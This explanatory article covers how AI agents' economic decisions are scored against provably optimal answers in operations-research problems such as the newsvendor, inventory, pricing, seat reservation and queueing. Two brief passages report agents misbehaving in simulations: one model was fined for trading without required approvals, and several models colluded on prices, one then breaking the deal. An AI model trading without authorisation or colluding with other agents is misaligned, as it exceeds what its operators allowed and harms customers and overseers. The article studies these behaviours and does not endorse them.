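# Measuring the economic rationality of AI agents with operations problems that have provable optima

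## What does a known optimum add to a test of an AI agent's rationality?

Operations research (OR) is the mathematical study of how to manage things like stock, prices, queues and schedules. Mathematicians can prove or compute the best answer to some of its problems. Researchers now give these problems to language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions, see the results and act again. The researchers measure how far the agents' decisions fall short of the best ones, and treat the shortfall as a sign of how far the agents are from managing rationally.

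Suppose an agent runs a newsstand. Each evening it orders copies for the next day at $1 each. It sells them for $4 each and throws away any left over. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300 and is independent from day to day. The agent should order another copy as long as that copy's expected revenue exceeds its cost. The 225th copy sells only if at least 225 customers come, which happens on 76 days in 300, so it brings in about $1.01 on average. The 226th sells on 75 days in 300 and brings in exactly $1 on average, which only covers its cost, so the best order is 225. If copies cost $3 instead, the best order is 75.

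This is known in OR as the newsvendor problem. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), language models placed orders in a version with the same two best answers, 225 for a high-margin product and 75 for a low-margin one. OpenAI's GPT-4 ordered about 182 on average where 225 was best, and about 175 where 75 was best. At the newsstand's prices, an order of 182 gives an expected profit (the average over many such days) of $326, about 4% less than the $339 from the best order. At the $3 cost, the best order gives an expected profit of $38 a day, while an order of 175 gives an expected loss of $28. The main thing a known optimum adds is a measure, in dollars of expected profit, of how far each decision falls short of the best one, so nobody has to judge whether 175 was a reasonable order.

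The best rule for the newsstand is to order 225 copies every day. Tins of soup keep overnight, so the best order for soup depends on what is already on the shelf and what is on its way. The answer is then a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation that can arise in the task. The optimal policy has the best expected result among policies that use only what the decision-maker can know at each step.

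### The sense of "rational"

Here, an agent is rational to the extent that it maximises the expected value of its assigned goal given what it can know. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that pay for their tools. The agent earns a fixed reward for a correct answer and pays for each tool call, and its score is minus infinity if it exceeds its budget. An economically rational agent maximises its expected score, so it uses a cheap tool when that is enough and stops when no tool would help.

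This is a narrow notion of rationality. An agent that orders 225 papers and meets 40 customers has lost money through bad luck but made no error. The reasoning behind the order doesn't matter either, and the agent doesn't choose the goal. Most people would call it sensible for a human newsagent to order extra papers because regular customers hate to find the rack empty, but it is an error for an agent instructed to maximise expected profit.

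### Consistency tests need no right answer

Economists also test rationality through revealed preference, which compares what a chooser picks with what else it could have afforded. If an agent buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, and later, at different prices, buys B when A is strictly cheaper, no stable preference explains both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids such reversals, including those that run through a chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices obeys the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function (a numerical ranking of the baskets) would have produced it. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in this sense.

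Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the test on GPT-3.5. The model split 100 points between two goods, 25 times at random prices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice: risk, time, sharing with another person, and food. Scores run up to 1, and a score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear if the chooser is allowed to waste about 5% of its budget. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 or more in every domain, while people given the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers broke the axiom. When the researchers reworded prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", the model's averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, even though the budgets were unchanged.

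Consistency tests can detect an agent whose choices change with the phrasing, but not one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. A newsstand agent that orders 150 copies whatever they cost would pass any consistency test, because its orders fit the stable goal of minimizing the expected mismatch between papers and customers. When copies cost $3, this agent earns the shop $1 a day, while the best order earns $38. Andrews warns more generally that a coherent model may have terrible beliefs and a terrible objective.

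In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) scored models on four axioms that underlie expected-utility theory. Models that reason before answering complied more often. They then primed one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to feel fear. It refused nearly every gamble across the range they tried, yet emotional priming lowered axiom scores only modestly. If the assigned goal had been to maximise expected money, each refusal of a favourable gamble would have been a measurable loss.

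An optimum can be known only once someone has fixed the goal. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) use benchmarks for buying, scheduling and pricing tasks with a well-defined best action. They use separate "litmus tests" for trade-offs such as total output against equal shares, where they hold that no answer is objectively right and the score records a tendency. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that an agent with unusual values can be fully consistent and still disagree with the known optimum, and that an agent can match the optimum on one decision while its other choices contradict each other.

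### Profit in a simulated business has no known ceiling

The other common approach has the agent run a whole business and measures how much money it ends up with. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine and is scored on its final net worth. The human baseline was one person who worked at the task for five hours. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands over a simulated year. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

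Simulations of this kind expose failures that cannot occur in a newsvendor problem. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models ran a cross-border shop with $80,000 of starting capital. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, was fined an average of $51,750, mostly for trading without the approvals it needed. But the simulation has no known optimum. Pan and colleagues say that an open-ended market has no single correct course of action, so they wrote their own strategies, which use only information the agents can see. The best of these reached $436,195, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged $188,488. The most that anyone could earn is therefore at least $436,195 and may be much more, so the results give only a lower bound on how far the model fell short of the optimum.

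A known optimum sets an upper limit on an agent's score, which even a good rule may not do. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that ran 20 vending machines for 180 days with a fixed rule built on the newsvendor ratio. The rule finished with about 211,000 yuan. Four of the five models finished below it, the best of them with 148,000, but GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000. Treating the rule's result as the optimum would give that model a score of 147% of optimal.

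Total profit also mixes good decisions with bad ones. For each machine and day, Shi and colleagues searched for the best prices given the products and stock already in place, and measured how much expected gross profit the agent lost by charging its own prices instead. GPT-6.1 Sol, the richest agent, lost about 30 yuan per machine per day, or some 109,000 yuan over the whole run, while no other agent lost more than 4.32 yuan per machine per day. This error can't be seen in the final balance, and finding it required computing the optimal prices for each machine and day inside the simulation. Pricing loss can also mislead on its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest, 1.32 yuan, and wasted almost no stock, but it left machines completely empty on a quarter of machine-days and ended with less than half of what the rule earned.

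Profit can also come from deals with rivals, not just from running the shop well. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models ran rival machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but a reader can't tell from that figure alone how much came from managing stock well and how much from the deals.

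### How firmly is the optimum known?

Claims that an optimum is known vary widely in strength. The newsvendor problem has a formula for the best order. That order should meet all demand with a probability set by price and cost. For the $1 newspaper, the probability is three quarters, which anyone can check by hand, as above.

Other problems have no formula, but a computer can find the optimum by dynamic programming. It calculates the value of every possible state by adding the cost of the best action to the expected value of the next state, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, uses a stock problem in which orders take several periods to arrive and customers who find no stock are lost. The state consists of the stock on hand and every order in transit. The calculation takes about ten seconds when delivery takes four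 periods, but it grows exponentially with the delay. Most of Baek's instances allow 16 order sizes, from 0 to 15 units, so with a four-period delay the three orders in transit can combine in 4,096 ways. With a ten-period delay, nine orders are in transit and there are about 69 billion combinations, even before counting the possible levels of stock on hand.

When the optimum is unknown, the tester has to compare the agent with a bound or with the best-known method. A bound is a proven limit that no policy can beat. The true optimum may fall short of it, so a gap measured against a bound can overstate the agent's error. A gap measured against the best-known method can understate the error, and it is negative if the agent does better than that method. For delays of five to ten periods, Baek compared GPT-5.6 Sol's policies with standard ordering rules tuned to each instance, and the policies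 cost 2.5% to 4.1% less than the rules.

Some bounds are much more useful than others. In another of Baek's problems, which asks what range of products to offer, an existing method earns within 0.5% of a proven upper bound on all 971 test instances, so we know the optimum almost exactly without computing it. For one family of ordering rules, the proof guarantees only that the cost is at most 2.33 times the optimum, which is too loose to distinguish a good manager from a mediocre one.

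It also matters whether the agent could have known the optimum. In the hard version of the buying task in *EconEvals*, the agent chooses among 100 products without knowing how effective each one is, and learns from feedback over 100 attempts. Fish and colleagues know how effective each product is, so they can compute the best possible plan and divide the result of the agent's best plan by the result of that one. A perfectly rational agent could still score below 100%, because it has to use some attempts to learn which products are effective. The fair comparison would be with the optimal policy for learning and buying together, which is much harder to compute.

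### Acting, solving and writing

A language model can meet the same problem in three ways, which Baek numbers by the point at which the model comes in. At level 0 the model acts step by step. It sees the current stock and outstanding orders, places an order, sees the result and orders again, as the agents in *AIM-Bench* (2025) do over 20 rounds of newsvendor decisions. At level 1 the model solves one instance. It receives the instance's numbers and returns a complete policy, usually as code that turns any stock position into an order. At level 2 the model writes an algorithm. It receives only a description of the problem class and rough ranges for the numbers, and its algorithm must produce a good policy for instances the model has never seen.

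The boundaries between levels hold only if the tester enforces them. An algorithm written at level 2 could call the language model again on each new instance, so Baek forbids this and asks the code to finish its design work within 30 seconds per instance. Agents that are nominally acting day by day can also write policies. In *Business Arena*, they have a workspace where they can run programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it to write a repricing program that calculated the cost of each delivery route and kept a 15% minimum margin. After that, the program did much of the agent's pricing.

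A good result in one mode is weak evidence about another. In Baek's experiments, GPT-5.1 came within 0.07% of the minimum cost on one of the small stock problems when it solved that instance directly, but the algorithm it wrote for the whole class of problems cost 79% more than the minimum on the same instance. Baek did not test acting, but there are reasons to expect different results from it. A model that solves or writes in these experiments has up to an hour of computing time and can run a dynamic program, and the resulting policy treats the same situation the same way every time. An acting agent without such tools decides anew at each step, with the last few results in front of it.

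An agent's performance also depends on the setting. In *AllocBench* (2026), four frontier models had to spend a limited budget on types of item that might not come up again. When the task was abstract, each model waited for evidence that a type recurred more than 70% of the time, which is close to the optimal strategy. When the same problem was presented as a choice about tools, the models focused on the current case and mentioned the budget only when it had nearly run out. All four failed in one version of the tool framing.

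## What are the optimal answers in the classic problems?

The best newsstand order came from asking whether one more copy would pay for itself. Economists call this marginal reasoning, and it gives most of the known rules for stock, prices and queues. If a tester changes an assumption behind one of these rules but keeps the old formula, the supposed optimum is wrong, and so is every score measured against it.

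### One order for one season

Suppose a shop pays c for each unit, sells it for p, and gets s for each unit left at the end of the season. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. If the shop orders slightly more than q, demand exceeds q with probability 1 − F(q), and the extra unit earns p − c. With probability F(q) the extra unit stays on the shelf, and the shop loses c − s. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

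(1 − F(q)) × (p − c) > F(q) × (c − s)

As q grows, the left side falls and the right side rises. The best order q* is where they meet, which rearranges to

F(q*) = (p − c) / (p − s)

This probability of meeting all demand is called the critical fractile.

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, chose the numbers that many later experiments reuse. The price is 12, leftovers are worthless, and the cost is 3 for a high-profit product or 9 for a low-profit one. The critical fractiles are (12 − 3)/12 = 0.75 and (12 − 9)/12 = 0.25, so if demand is uniform between 0 and 300, the best orders are 225 and 75.

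With this demand, an order of q sells q − q²/600 units on average. An order of 225 sells about 140.6 units and brings in 1,687.5. It costs 675, so the expected profit is 1,012.5. For the low-profit product, an order of 75 also costs 675 but brings in only 787.5, so the expected profit is 112.5. The newsstand's prices were a third of these. Its profits of $339 and $38 are slightly more than a third because its demand was a whole number from 1 to 300, which averages 150.5 instead of 150. With whole-number demand, ordering 226 newspapers gives the same expected profit as ordering 225.

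The best order depends heavily on what happens to leftovers. If the shop can return unsold units of the high-profit product for 2 each, the fractile rises to 9/10 and the best order to 270. If it has to pay 3 to dispose of each one, the fractile falls to 9/15 and the best order to 180.

The economic theory behind these calculations is much older than the experiments. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) defined rational policy as maximising expected utility and included a penalty for running out of stock. If each unit of unmet demand costs B on top of the lost sale, and leftovers are worthless, an extra unit is worth p + B when a customer wants it. The best order q* then satisfies 1 − F(q*) = c/(p + B). For the low-profit product, a penalty of 6 per unit raises the best order from 75 to 150.

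Earlier writers had asked managers to choose a target probability of not running out. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any such target implies a cost of running out. In the low-profit case, a shop that aims to meet all demand 95% of the time acts as if each unserved customer cost it 168 beyond the lost sale, since the optimal chance of running out would then be 9/(12 + 168), or 5%.

Marginal reasoning can also lead to the wrong stock level. In one of their illustrations, the only costs are the cost of stock and a fixed penalty for any shortage, regardless of its size. Demand clusters around a typical value, so two stock levels satisfy the marginal condition. The expected loss is lowest near the higher level and has a local peak at the lower one. A solver that stops at the first solution it finds can pick the peak.

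The fractile formula maximises expected profit, and buyers with other preferences order different quantities. Schweitzer and Cachon proved that a buyer who hates waste, or who feels losses more strongly than gains, orders less than q*, and that a buyer who hates running out orders more. A risk-averse buyer also orders less than q*. The formula also assumes that the buyer knows the distribution of demand, F. Schweitzer and Cachon defend that assumption for firms with long records of similar products, and cite a fashion company whose demand patterns stayed much the same although its styles changed every year. Without such records, even a perfect reasoner can only estimate F, so its orders will scatter around q*.

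### Stock that keeps when customers wait

Suppose the shop sells tins of soup, and a customer who finds none waits for the next delivery. Each tin left at the end of the day costs the shop h in storage, and each waiting customer costs it b per day. An order takes a fixed number of days to arrive. The shop needs to track only its inventory position, which is the stock on the shelf plus everything on order, minus the tins it owes waiting customers. The optimal policy is to order enough each morning to bring the position up to a fixed level S, called the base stock.

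This is because each order determines the storage and waiting costs of only one day. Suppose the delay is two days, so this morning's order arrives on the morning of the day after tomorrow. By then all earlier orders have arrived but no later ones have, so the stock at the end of that day equals today's position after ordering minus three days of demand. Choosing today's order is therefore a newsvendor problem in which an extra tin saves b if it is needed and costs h if it isn't. S is the level that covers three days of demand with probability b/(b + h).

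This works only if the shop can reach S every day, which it can because demand only lowers the position. Each morning, the shop orders what it sold the day before.

If daily demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 tins and a standard deviation of 20, and h = $1 and b = $9, the target probability of meeting demand is 0.9. Three days of demand have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 35, so S is about 344. If the shelf holds 120 tins and 200 more are on their way, the shop orders 24, and it would order the same amount however those 320 tins were split between shelf and pipeline.

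This result depends on several conditions. The distribution of demand must stay the same. If demand drops after Christmas, the shop may be left with more stock than its new target, and it should have ordered less in December. The supplier must be able to fill any order. Delivery delays can be random, as long as orders arrive in the sequence they were placed.

The rule no longer works when each order carries a fixed charge, because topping up every morning becomes too expensive. Arrow and colleagues started with demand that is constant and known. If each order costs $200 to place, demand is 100 units a day and storage costs $1 per unit per day, the best plan is to order 200 units every two days, just as the stock runs out. Ordering and storage then cost $100 a day each, or $200 in total, compared with $250 for ordering either every day or every four days. Arrow and colleagues credit essentially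 this solution to R. H. Wilson. For random demand, they looked for two numbers instead of one, a reorder point and a maximum level. The shop orders nothing until stock falls to the reorder point, then orders up to the maximum.

### When customers leave instead of waiting

If a customer who finds no soup buys it elsewhere, a base-stock policy is still optimal when there is no delivery delay, but with a delay the inventory position is no longer enough to determine the optimal order.

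Suppose two shops each face demand of exactly 5 tins a day and a two-day delivery delay. The first has 10 tins on the shelf and nothing due tomorrow. It will sell 5 today and 5 tomorrow, so it needs to order 5 for the day after. The second has an empty shelf and 10 tins due tomorrow. It will lose 5 sales today, sell 5 tins tomorrow and still have 5 for the following day, so it should order nothing. Both shops have an inventory position of 10, but they need different orders. If customers waited for stock instead of leaving, the second shop would use 5 of tomorrow's tins to serve today's customers, and both shops would need to order 5.

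An optimal policy for lost sales therefore has to track the shelf and each outstanding order separately. For the two-day delay, let x be the stock on the shelf and y the amount due tomorrow. Let z be today's order, D today's random demand and b the profit lost with each missed sale. The optimal policy solves

g + v(x, y) = minimum over z of { h·E[(x − D)⁺] + b·E[(D − x)⁺] + E[v((x − D)⁺ + y, z)] }

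Here E is the average over demand, and (x − D)⁺ is the larger of x − D and zero. The number g is the lowest achievable average cost per day, and v(x, y) measures how much better or worse than usual it is to start from x and y. The first two terms are today's storage costs and lost profit. Today's order z can't change them and appears only in the last term, as part of tomorrow's state. Nobody has a general formula for the solution, so a computer has to find v by dynamic programming.

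Each extra period of delay adds another quantity to the state, so Baek has exact optima only for delays of up to four periods. Operations researchers have worked on shortcuts for decades. Zipkin (2008), in *Old and New Methods for Lost-Sales Inventory Systems*, called the problem "notoriously difficult" and tested a range of plausible rules. Several did reasonably well, but none was perfect. The ordinary base-stock policy did badly, although it is optimal when customers wait for stock.

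Simple policies are close to optimal at two extremes. As the delivery delay grows without limit, ordering the same amount every day becomes close to optimal, because today's stock is almost no guide to the stock when the order arrives, so there is little point in reacting to it. As lost sales become very expensive, base-stock policies become close to optimal, because a shop that almost never runs out hardly ever loses a customer, so it matters less whether customers leave or wait. An agent that behaves well at one extreme may therefore be using a rule that fails between them.

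### One price for one product

A shop that raises its price earns more on each unit but sells fewer units. Suppose the shop is the only seller, pays 20 for each unit, and sells 100 − p units at price p. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units at a margin of 40 and makes 1,600. At 61 it earns 1 more on each of 39 sales but loses one sale that would have earned 40, so it makes 1,599. It also makes 1,599 at 59.

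For any straight-line demand curve, the best price is halfway between the unit cost and the price at which nobody buys. If the unit cost rises from 20 to 30, the best price rises by only 5, from 60 to 65. A shop that adds a fixed margin to cost would raise its price to 70 and make a profit of 1,200 instead of 1,225.

The calculation assumes that the demand curve is known and fixed. If the shop has a rival, its sales at a price of 60 depend on what the rival charges, and the rival may respond to a price cut. The optimal price then depends on how the rival behaves, so a tester has to specify that behavior. The calculation also assumes that the shop can get as many units as it can sell. With only 30 units in stock, the shop should charge 70, where demand is exactly 30.

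### Reserving seats for late, high-paying passengers

Airlines usually sell discount tickets early and full-fare tickets late. An airline that sells too many discount seats turns away people who would have paid more, and one that holds back too many flies with empty seats. Littlewood's *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972) introduced the idea of maximising a flight's revenue instead of its number of passengers.

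Suppose the full fare is $400, the discount fare is $200, and full-fare demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A discount customer asks for a seat when x seats remain. If the airline sells, it gets $200 for certain. If it refuses, it will sell that last seat for $400 only if at least x full-fare customers turn up. It should refuse as long as $400 times that probability is more than $200, so it should reserve 50 seats for full-fare customers, because the chance of filling all 50 is 200/400, or one half.

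This is the newsvendor problem again. Reserving a seat costs the airline a $200 discount fare, and the reserved seat sells for $400, so the critical fractile is (400 − 200)/400, or 0.5. On a plane with 150 seats and plenty of discount customers, reserving 50 gives an expected revenue of $35,000, while reserving either none or 100 gives $30,000. If the discount fare falls to $100, the airline should reserve 75.

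van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, set out what the rule needs. Discount customers must all book before full-fare ones. Demand for one fare must be independent of demand for the other. The airline must care about average revenue, which is reasonable for a firm that sells thousands of flights. Each customer must also want one fare only, and van Ryzin and Talluri say plainly that this does not hold in practice. Some people whom the airline refuses a discount seat will pay the full fare. If one in five does, refusing is worth more, and the same marginal reasoning raises the reserve from 50 seats to about 62.

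With three or more fares, the answer is still exact but harder to find. If the airline adds a $100 fare that books before the others, and demand for the $200 fare is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the airline still keeps 50 seats for the $400 fare alone. It also keeps a larger number, y, for the two higher fares together. At the optimal y, there is a 100/400 probability that demand for the $400 fare exceeds 50 and combined demand for the two fares also exceeds y. Demand for the $400 fare exceeds 50 half the time. In those cases, combined demand is equally likely to be above or below 125, so y is 125.

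Most airlines use approximations that they adopted before anyone had solved the general problem. One of the two most popular, EMSR-b, treats all the higher fares as a single fare at their average price, and here would reserve about 118 seats instead of the optimal 125. The other, EMSR-a, applies Littlewood's rule to each pair of fares and adds up the results. Here it gives exactly 125, though van Ryzin and Talluri report that it usually does worse. In studies by Peter Belobaba, who devised both, EMSR-b was consistently within 0.5% of the optimal revenue, while EMSR-a could miss it by nearly 1.5%. So an agent that reproduces standard airline practice would be slightly off the optimum, and only a precise test would detect the difference.

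### Selling a fixed stock by a deadline

Retailers of seasonal clothes can't reorder either. Gallego and van Ryzin (1994), in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons*, describe a New York fashion company that needed six to eight months to produce a garment and planned to sell out in as little as nine weeks. Its manager can change the price at any time, and the best price depends on how much stock and time are left. It falls as time passes without a sale and jumps after each sale, because fewer items remain.

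Gallego and van Ryzin found an exact formula for this policy only when demand falls exponentially with price. In general, finding the optimum requires solving a continuous-time dynamic program, and Wang, Deng and Ye (2018) say in *Close the Gaps* that computing its value is hard even when the seller knows the demand curve. Researchers often use an upper bound instead. They assume that customers arrive at exactly the average rate, with no randomness, and compute the most revenue a seller could earn.

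No real policy can beat this number, for two reasons. Whatever prices a seller charges, its average total sales can't exceed its stock. The revenue rate is also a concave function of the sales rate, so a seller whose sales rate varies earns no more than one who sells steadily at the same average rate.

Without randomness, the best plan is a single price, the higher of the price that maximises revenue and the price that sells all the stock exactly by the deadline. Suppose a shop has already paid for 30 coats and expects demand of 100 − p over the season at price p. Ignoring the stock limit, revenue is highest at a price of 50, but 50 people would then want a coat. The price that sells exactly 30 is 70, so the bound is 30 × 70 = 2,100.

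With random arrivals, a shop that charges 70 all season sells about 27.8 coats on average, because in some seasons fewer than 30 customers come and in others the extra ones find nothing left. Its expected revenue is about 1,947, or 93% of the bound, so the optimum lies between 1,947 and 2,100. If the shop had 3,000 coats and a hundred times as many customers, the same fixed price would earn more than 99% of the bound. Gallego and van Ryzin proved that, in general, a single well-chosen price becomes nearly as good as any policy as the volume of sales grows. Changing prices to track random changes in demand then brings in little extra.

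They concluded that this can't be the main reason airline fares vary so much, because the optimal price in their model moved by around 10% or less, while airline fares can differ by 100%. They suggest instead that demand itself shifts between days and seasons, and that airlines use a small set of fixed fares to approximate the right price for each flight.

Their model also assumes that customers look only at today's price. If customers learn that coats get cheaper in the last week, many of them will wait, and the policy that was optimal before will lose money. The model further assumes that the seller knows the demand curve. Wang and colleagues designed a method for sellers who don't, which tests prices in a range that narrows as sales go on. Apart from slowly growing logarithmic factors, its revenue loss relative to the bound shrinks as fast as that of a seller who knows the best fixed price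 from the start. It's therefore fair to expect even an agent that doesn't know the demand curve to come close to the bound when volumes are large, but not when it has only 30 coats to sell.

### How long should a queue get?

In 1964 and 1965, Wayne Leeman and Thomas Saaty argued in the journal *Operations Research* about whether to charge people for joining a queue. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) made the argument quantitative. One server takes an average of one hour per customer, and customers arrive at random, on average one every two hours. A customer gains 5 from being served and loses 1 for every hour spent waiting or being served. Each new arrival sees how many people are there and either joins or leaves for good.

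If four people are already there, a newcomer expects to spend five hours in the system and just breaks even. With five there, the newcomer would lose 1. Naor assumed that customers who break even join, so customers who think only of themselves join until there are five in the system. This limit depends on the reward, the waiting cost and the speed of service, but not on how often customers arrive, which Naor took as a sign that it couldn't be best for everyone.

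To find the best limit for the customers as a group, he calculated, for a given limit, how often each number of people is in the system. He used this to calculate the average net gain per hour, which is the rewards of everyone admitted minus the waiting costs of everyone present. For the numbers above, his formulas give the following.

| Most people allowed in the system | Share of arrivals who leave | Average number in the system | Net gain per hour |
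|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.33 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 0.57 | 1.571 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.73 | 1.600 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.84 | 1.581 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.90 | 1.556 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.00 | 1.500 |

The best limit is 3 customers. A customer who joins behind three others expects to gain 1, but everyone who arrives while that customer is still there has to wait longer. Selfish customers ignore this delay and join too often, which loses the group about 3% of its possible gain. The best limit falls as arrivals become more frequent, from 4 with one arrival every ten hours to 1 with four arrivals an hour.

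A toll can make selfish customers keep to the limit that is best for the group. Any charge above 1 and up to 2 makes the fourth place unattractive but leaves the third worth taking, so the queue stops at 3. The group loses nothing from the toll if the money is given back or spent usefully. A toll collector maximising its own income would charge 4. Then only people who find the server free would join, and the net gain would fall to 1.333. The optimal limit is therefore 5 for selfish customers, 3 for the group and 1 for the toll collector. A tester has to tell the agent whose interest it is serving.

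For some numbers, two limits are equally good. With the same reward and waiting cost and three arrivals an hour, limits of 1 and 2 both give a net gain of 3 per hour. *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (Cohen, Subramanian and Zhang, 2022) deals with such ties in studying a dispatcher who doesn't know how fast customers arrive or how fast the server works. With its method, the dispatcher learns these rates from the queue itself. If it is right to admit somebody, the total expected loss compared with a dispatcher who knows the rates stays below a fixed amount, however many customers come. If the right policy is to admit nobody, the loss keeps growing, though only very slowly, because the dispatcher must keep admitting a few customers to learn how fast the server works.

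Naor called some of his assumptions gross simplifications, such as that rewards and waiting costs are the same for everyone and that the time a service still needs doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. He argued that selfish customers would still overcrowd the queue without these assumptions, although the best limit would be harder to compute. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* (1971) showed that a fixed limit stays optimal when arrivals follow a more general random pattern, and that selfish behaviour is still not, in general, best for the group. The conclusion can change if the value of the service depends on how crowded it is, and Naor noted that in some such cases the authorities should pay people to join.

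### Whom to serve first

A server with several kinds of customer also has to choose the order in which to serve them. Suppose a repair shop has two jobs. The first takes two hours, and its customer loses $3 for each hour until it is done. The second takes one hour, and its customer loses $2 an hour. If the shop starts with the customer who loses more per hour, the two customers lose a total of 2 × $3 + 3 × $2 = $12. If it starts with the other customer, they lose 1 × $2 + 3 × $3 = $11.

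The rule is to multiply each customer's hourly cost of waiting, c, by the service rate, μ (mu), which is the number of such jobs the server could finish per hour, and serve the customer with the highest product first. The first job scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the second 2 × 1 = 2. To see why the rule works, take any two neighbouring jobs in the schedule, A and B. Doing A first makes B wait 1/μ_A hours longer, which costs c_B/μ_A. Doing B first costs c_A/μ_B. So A should go first exactly when c_A·μ_A is larger than c_B·μ_B. Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the other jobs, so a swap can improve any schedule that breaks the rule, and only schedules that follow it can be optimal.

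This is called the c-mu rule. Cohen and colleagues cite proofs by Smith in 1956, Cox and Smith in 1961, and others in the 1980s. These cover cases beyond the repair shop, including ones where new customers keep arriving at random.

The rule works only if a job's waiting cost per hour stays constant. If the first owner must pay a $100 penalty unless the repair is finished within two hours, that job should go first. Switching between kinds of job must also take no time or money, because a server that loses half an hour at every change should finish several similar jobs in a row.

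The best order also changes when some customers give up and leave. In systems with many servers, a better guide is then cμ/θ, where θ (theta) is the rate at which a given kind of customer gives up. Customers with a cμ of 2 and a θ of 1 score 2, and customers with a cμ of 1.5 and a θ of 0.5 score 3, so the second kind goes first. Serving the less patient customers saves less waiting because they would soon have left anyway. The rule only makes sense if nobody minds customers leaving, so a hospital could not use it in this form.

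The c-mu rule can fail badly in a network, where customers leave one server and queue for the next. Finishing a job at the first station doesn't immediately reduce costs if the job then waits at the second at the same hourly cost. A server that follows the rule may also leave another station without work. Dynamic programming gives the exact optimum for small networks, such as the two-server ones that language models solved in Baek's tests. For larger networks, Baek could compare the models only with the best policies earlier researchers had found.

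## How should the distance from the optimum be scored?

The simplest score is the order error, the agent's order q minus the best order q*. The newsvendor product that sells for 12 has a best order of 225 at a unit cost of 3 and 75 at a unit cost of 9, so a shop that always orders the average demand of 150 has errors of −75 and +75. Researchers usually convert such errors into percentages, fractions or money to compare products and agents, and the conversion can change which agent looks better.

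### Errors in the order

*Large Language Newsvendor* divides the order error by q*, which makes the same error look smaller when demand is larger. One experiment added 900 units to every demand, so that demand ran from 901 to 1,200. The first 900 units are certain to sell, so the uncertain part of the problem stays the same and the best orders rise by 900. At the low cost, the small open model LLaMA-8B ordered 77 units too few before the shift and 123 too few after it, although the prompt now contained the formula for the best order. As a percentage of q*, its error fell from 34% to 11%. As a percentage of the width of the demand range, 300, its error rose from 26% to 41%.

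The anchoring factor α measures how far an order is from the best one as a fraction of the distance between the best order and average demand μ:

α = (q* − q) / (q* − μ)

The factor is 0 for the best order, q*, and 1 for an order equal to average demand. GPT-4 ordered 182 units on average at the low cost, a factor of 0.57, and 175 at the high cost, a factor of 1.33. A factor above 1 means the order is on the wrong side of average demand. The measure becomes unstable when q* is close to average demand. An order 10 units too low gives a factor of 0.13 if q* is 225, but 0.67 if q* is 165.

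*AIM-Bench* reports α itself, while *Large Language Newsvendor* reports 1 − α and calls it the mean adjustment score. The second paper describes a score of 1 as full adjustment from average demand to the best order and 0 as none, but its printed formula, (q* − μ)/(q − μ), is inverted. With that formula, an order of 182 would score 2.3, and an order of 150 would have no score because the denominator would be zero. The published scores match the description instead. For example, GPT-4's two scores at the low cost average 0.43, which is (182 − 150)/75. The results are usable, but anyone who copies the formula will get different numbers.

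A third measure is the implied critical fractile, the fractile at which the agent's order would have been optimal. For a single order it is F(q), the probability that demand is at most q. GPT-4's orders imply fractiles of 0.61 and 0.58, against true values of 0.75 and 0.25, so tripling the cost hardly changed its orders. When unsold stock carries over and deliveries take time, no single order corresponds to a fractile. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the share of periods that end with stock left over, and checks how much it rises between products with true fractiles of 0.50 and 0.95. Delivery delays stop this share from matching the true fractile exactly. Even under the paper's standard OR rule, the share rose only from 0.47 to 0.60, so the paper uses the measure only to rank methods.

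### Errors in money

For uniform demand, the lost expected profit has a simple formula. With a price of 12 and a range of 300, it is

12 × (q − q*)² / (2 × 300) = (q − q*)² / 50

An error of 10 units costs 2 a day, and an error of 75 costs 112.5. Profit therefore changes little near the best order and falls increasingly fast further away. For other kinds of demand, a small error costs more if demand is more concentrated near the best order. If demand is normally distributed with the same average and a standard deviation of 50, a small error in the low-cost case loses nearly twice as much profit as under uniform demand.

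Here are the scores of the shop that always orders 150:

| Measure | Unit cost 3 | Unit cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Order error | −75 | +75 |
| Error as a share of the best order | −33% | +100% |
| Anchoring factor | 1 | 1 |
| Implied critical fractile (true value) | 0.5 (0.75) | 0.5 (0.25) |
| Expected profit per day | 900 | 0 |
| Best expected profit per day | 1,012.5 | 112.5 |
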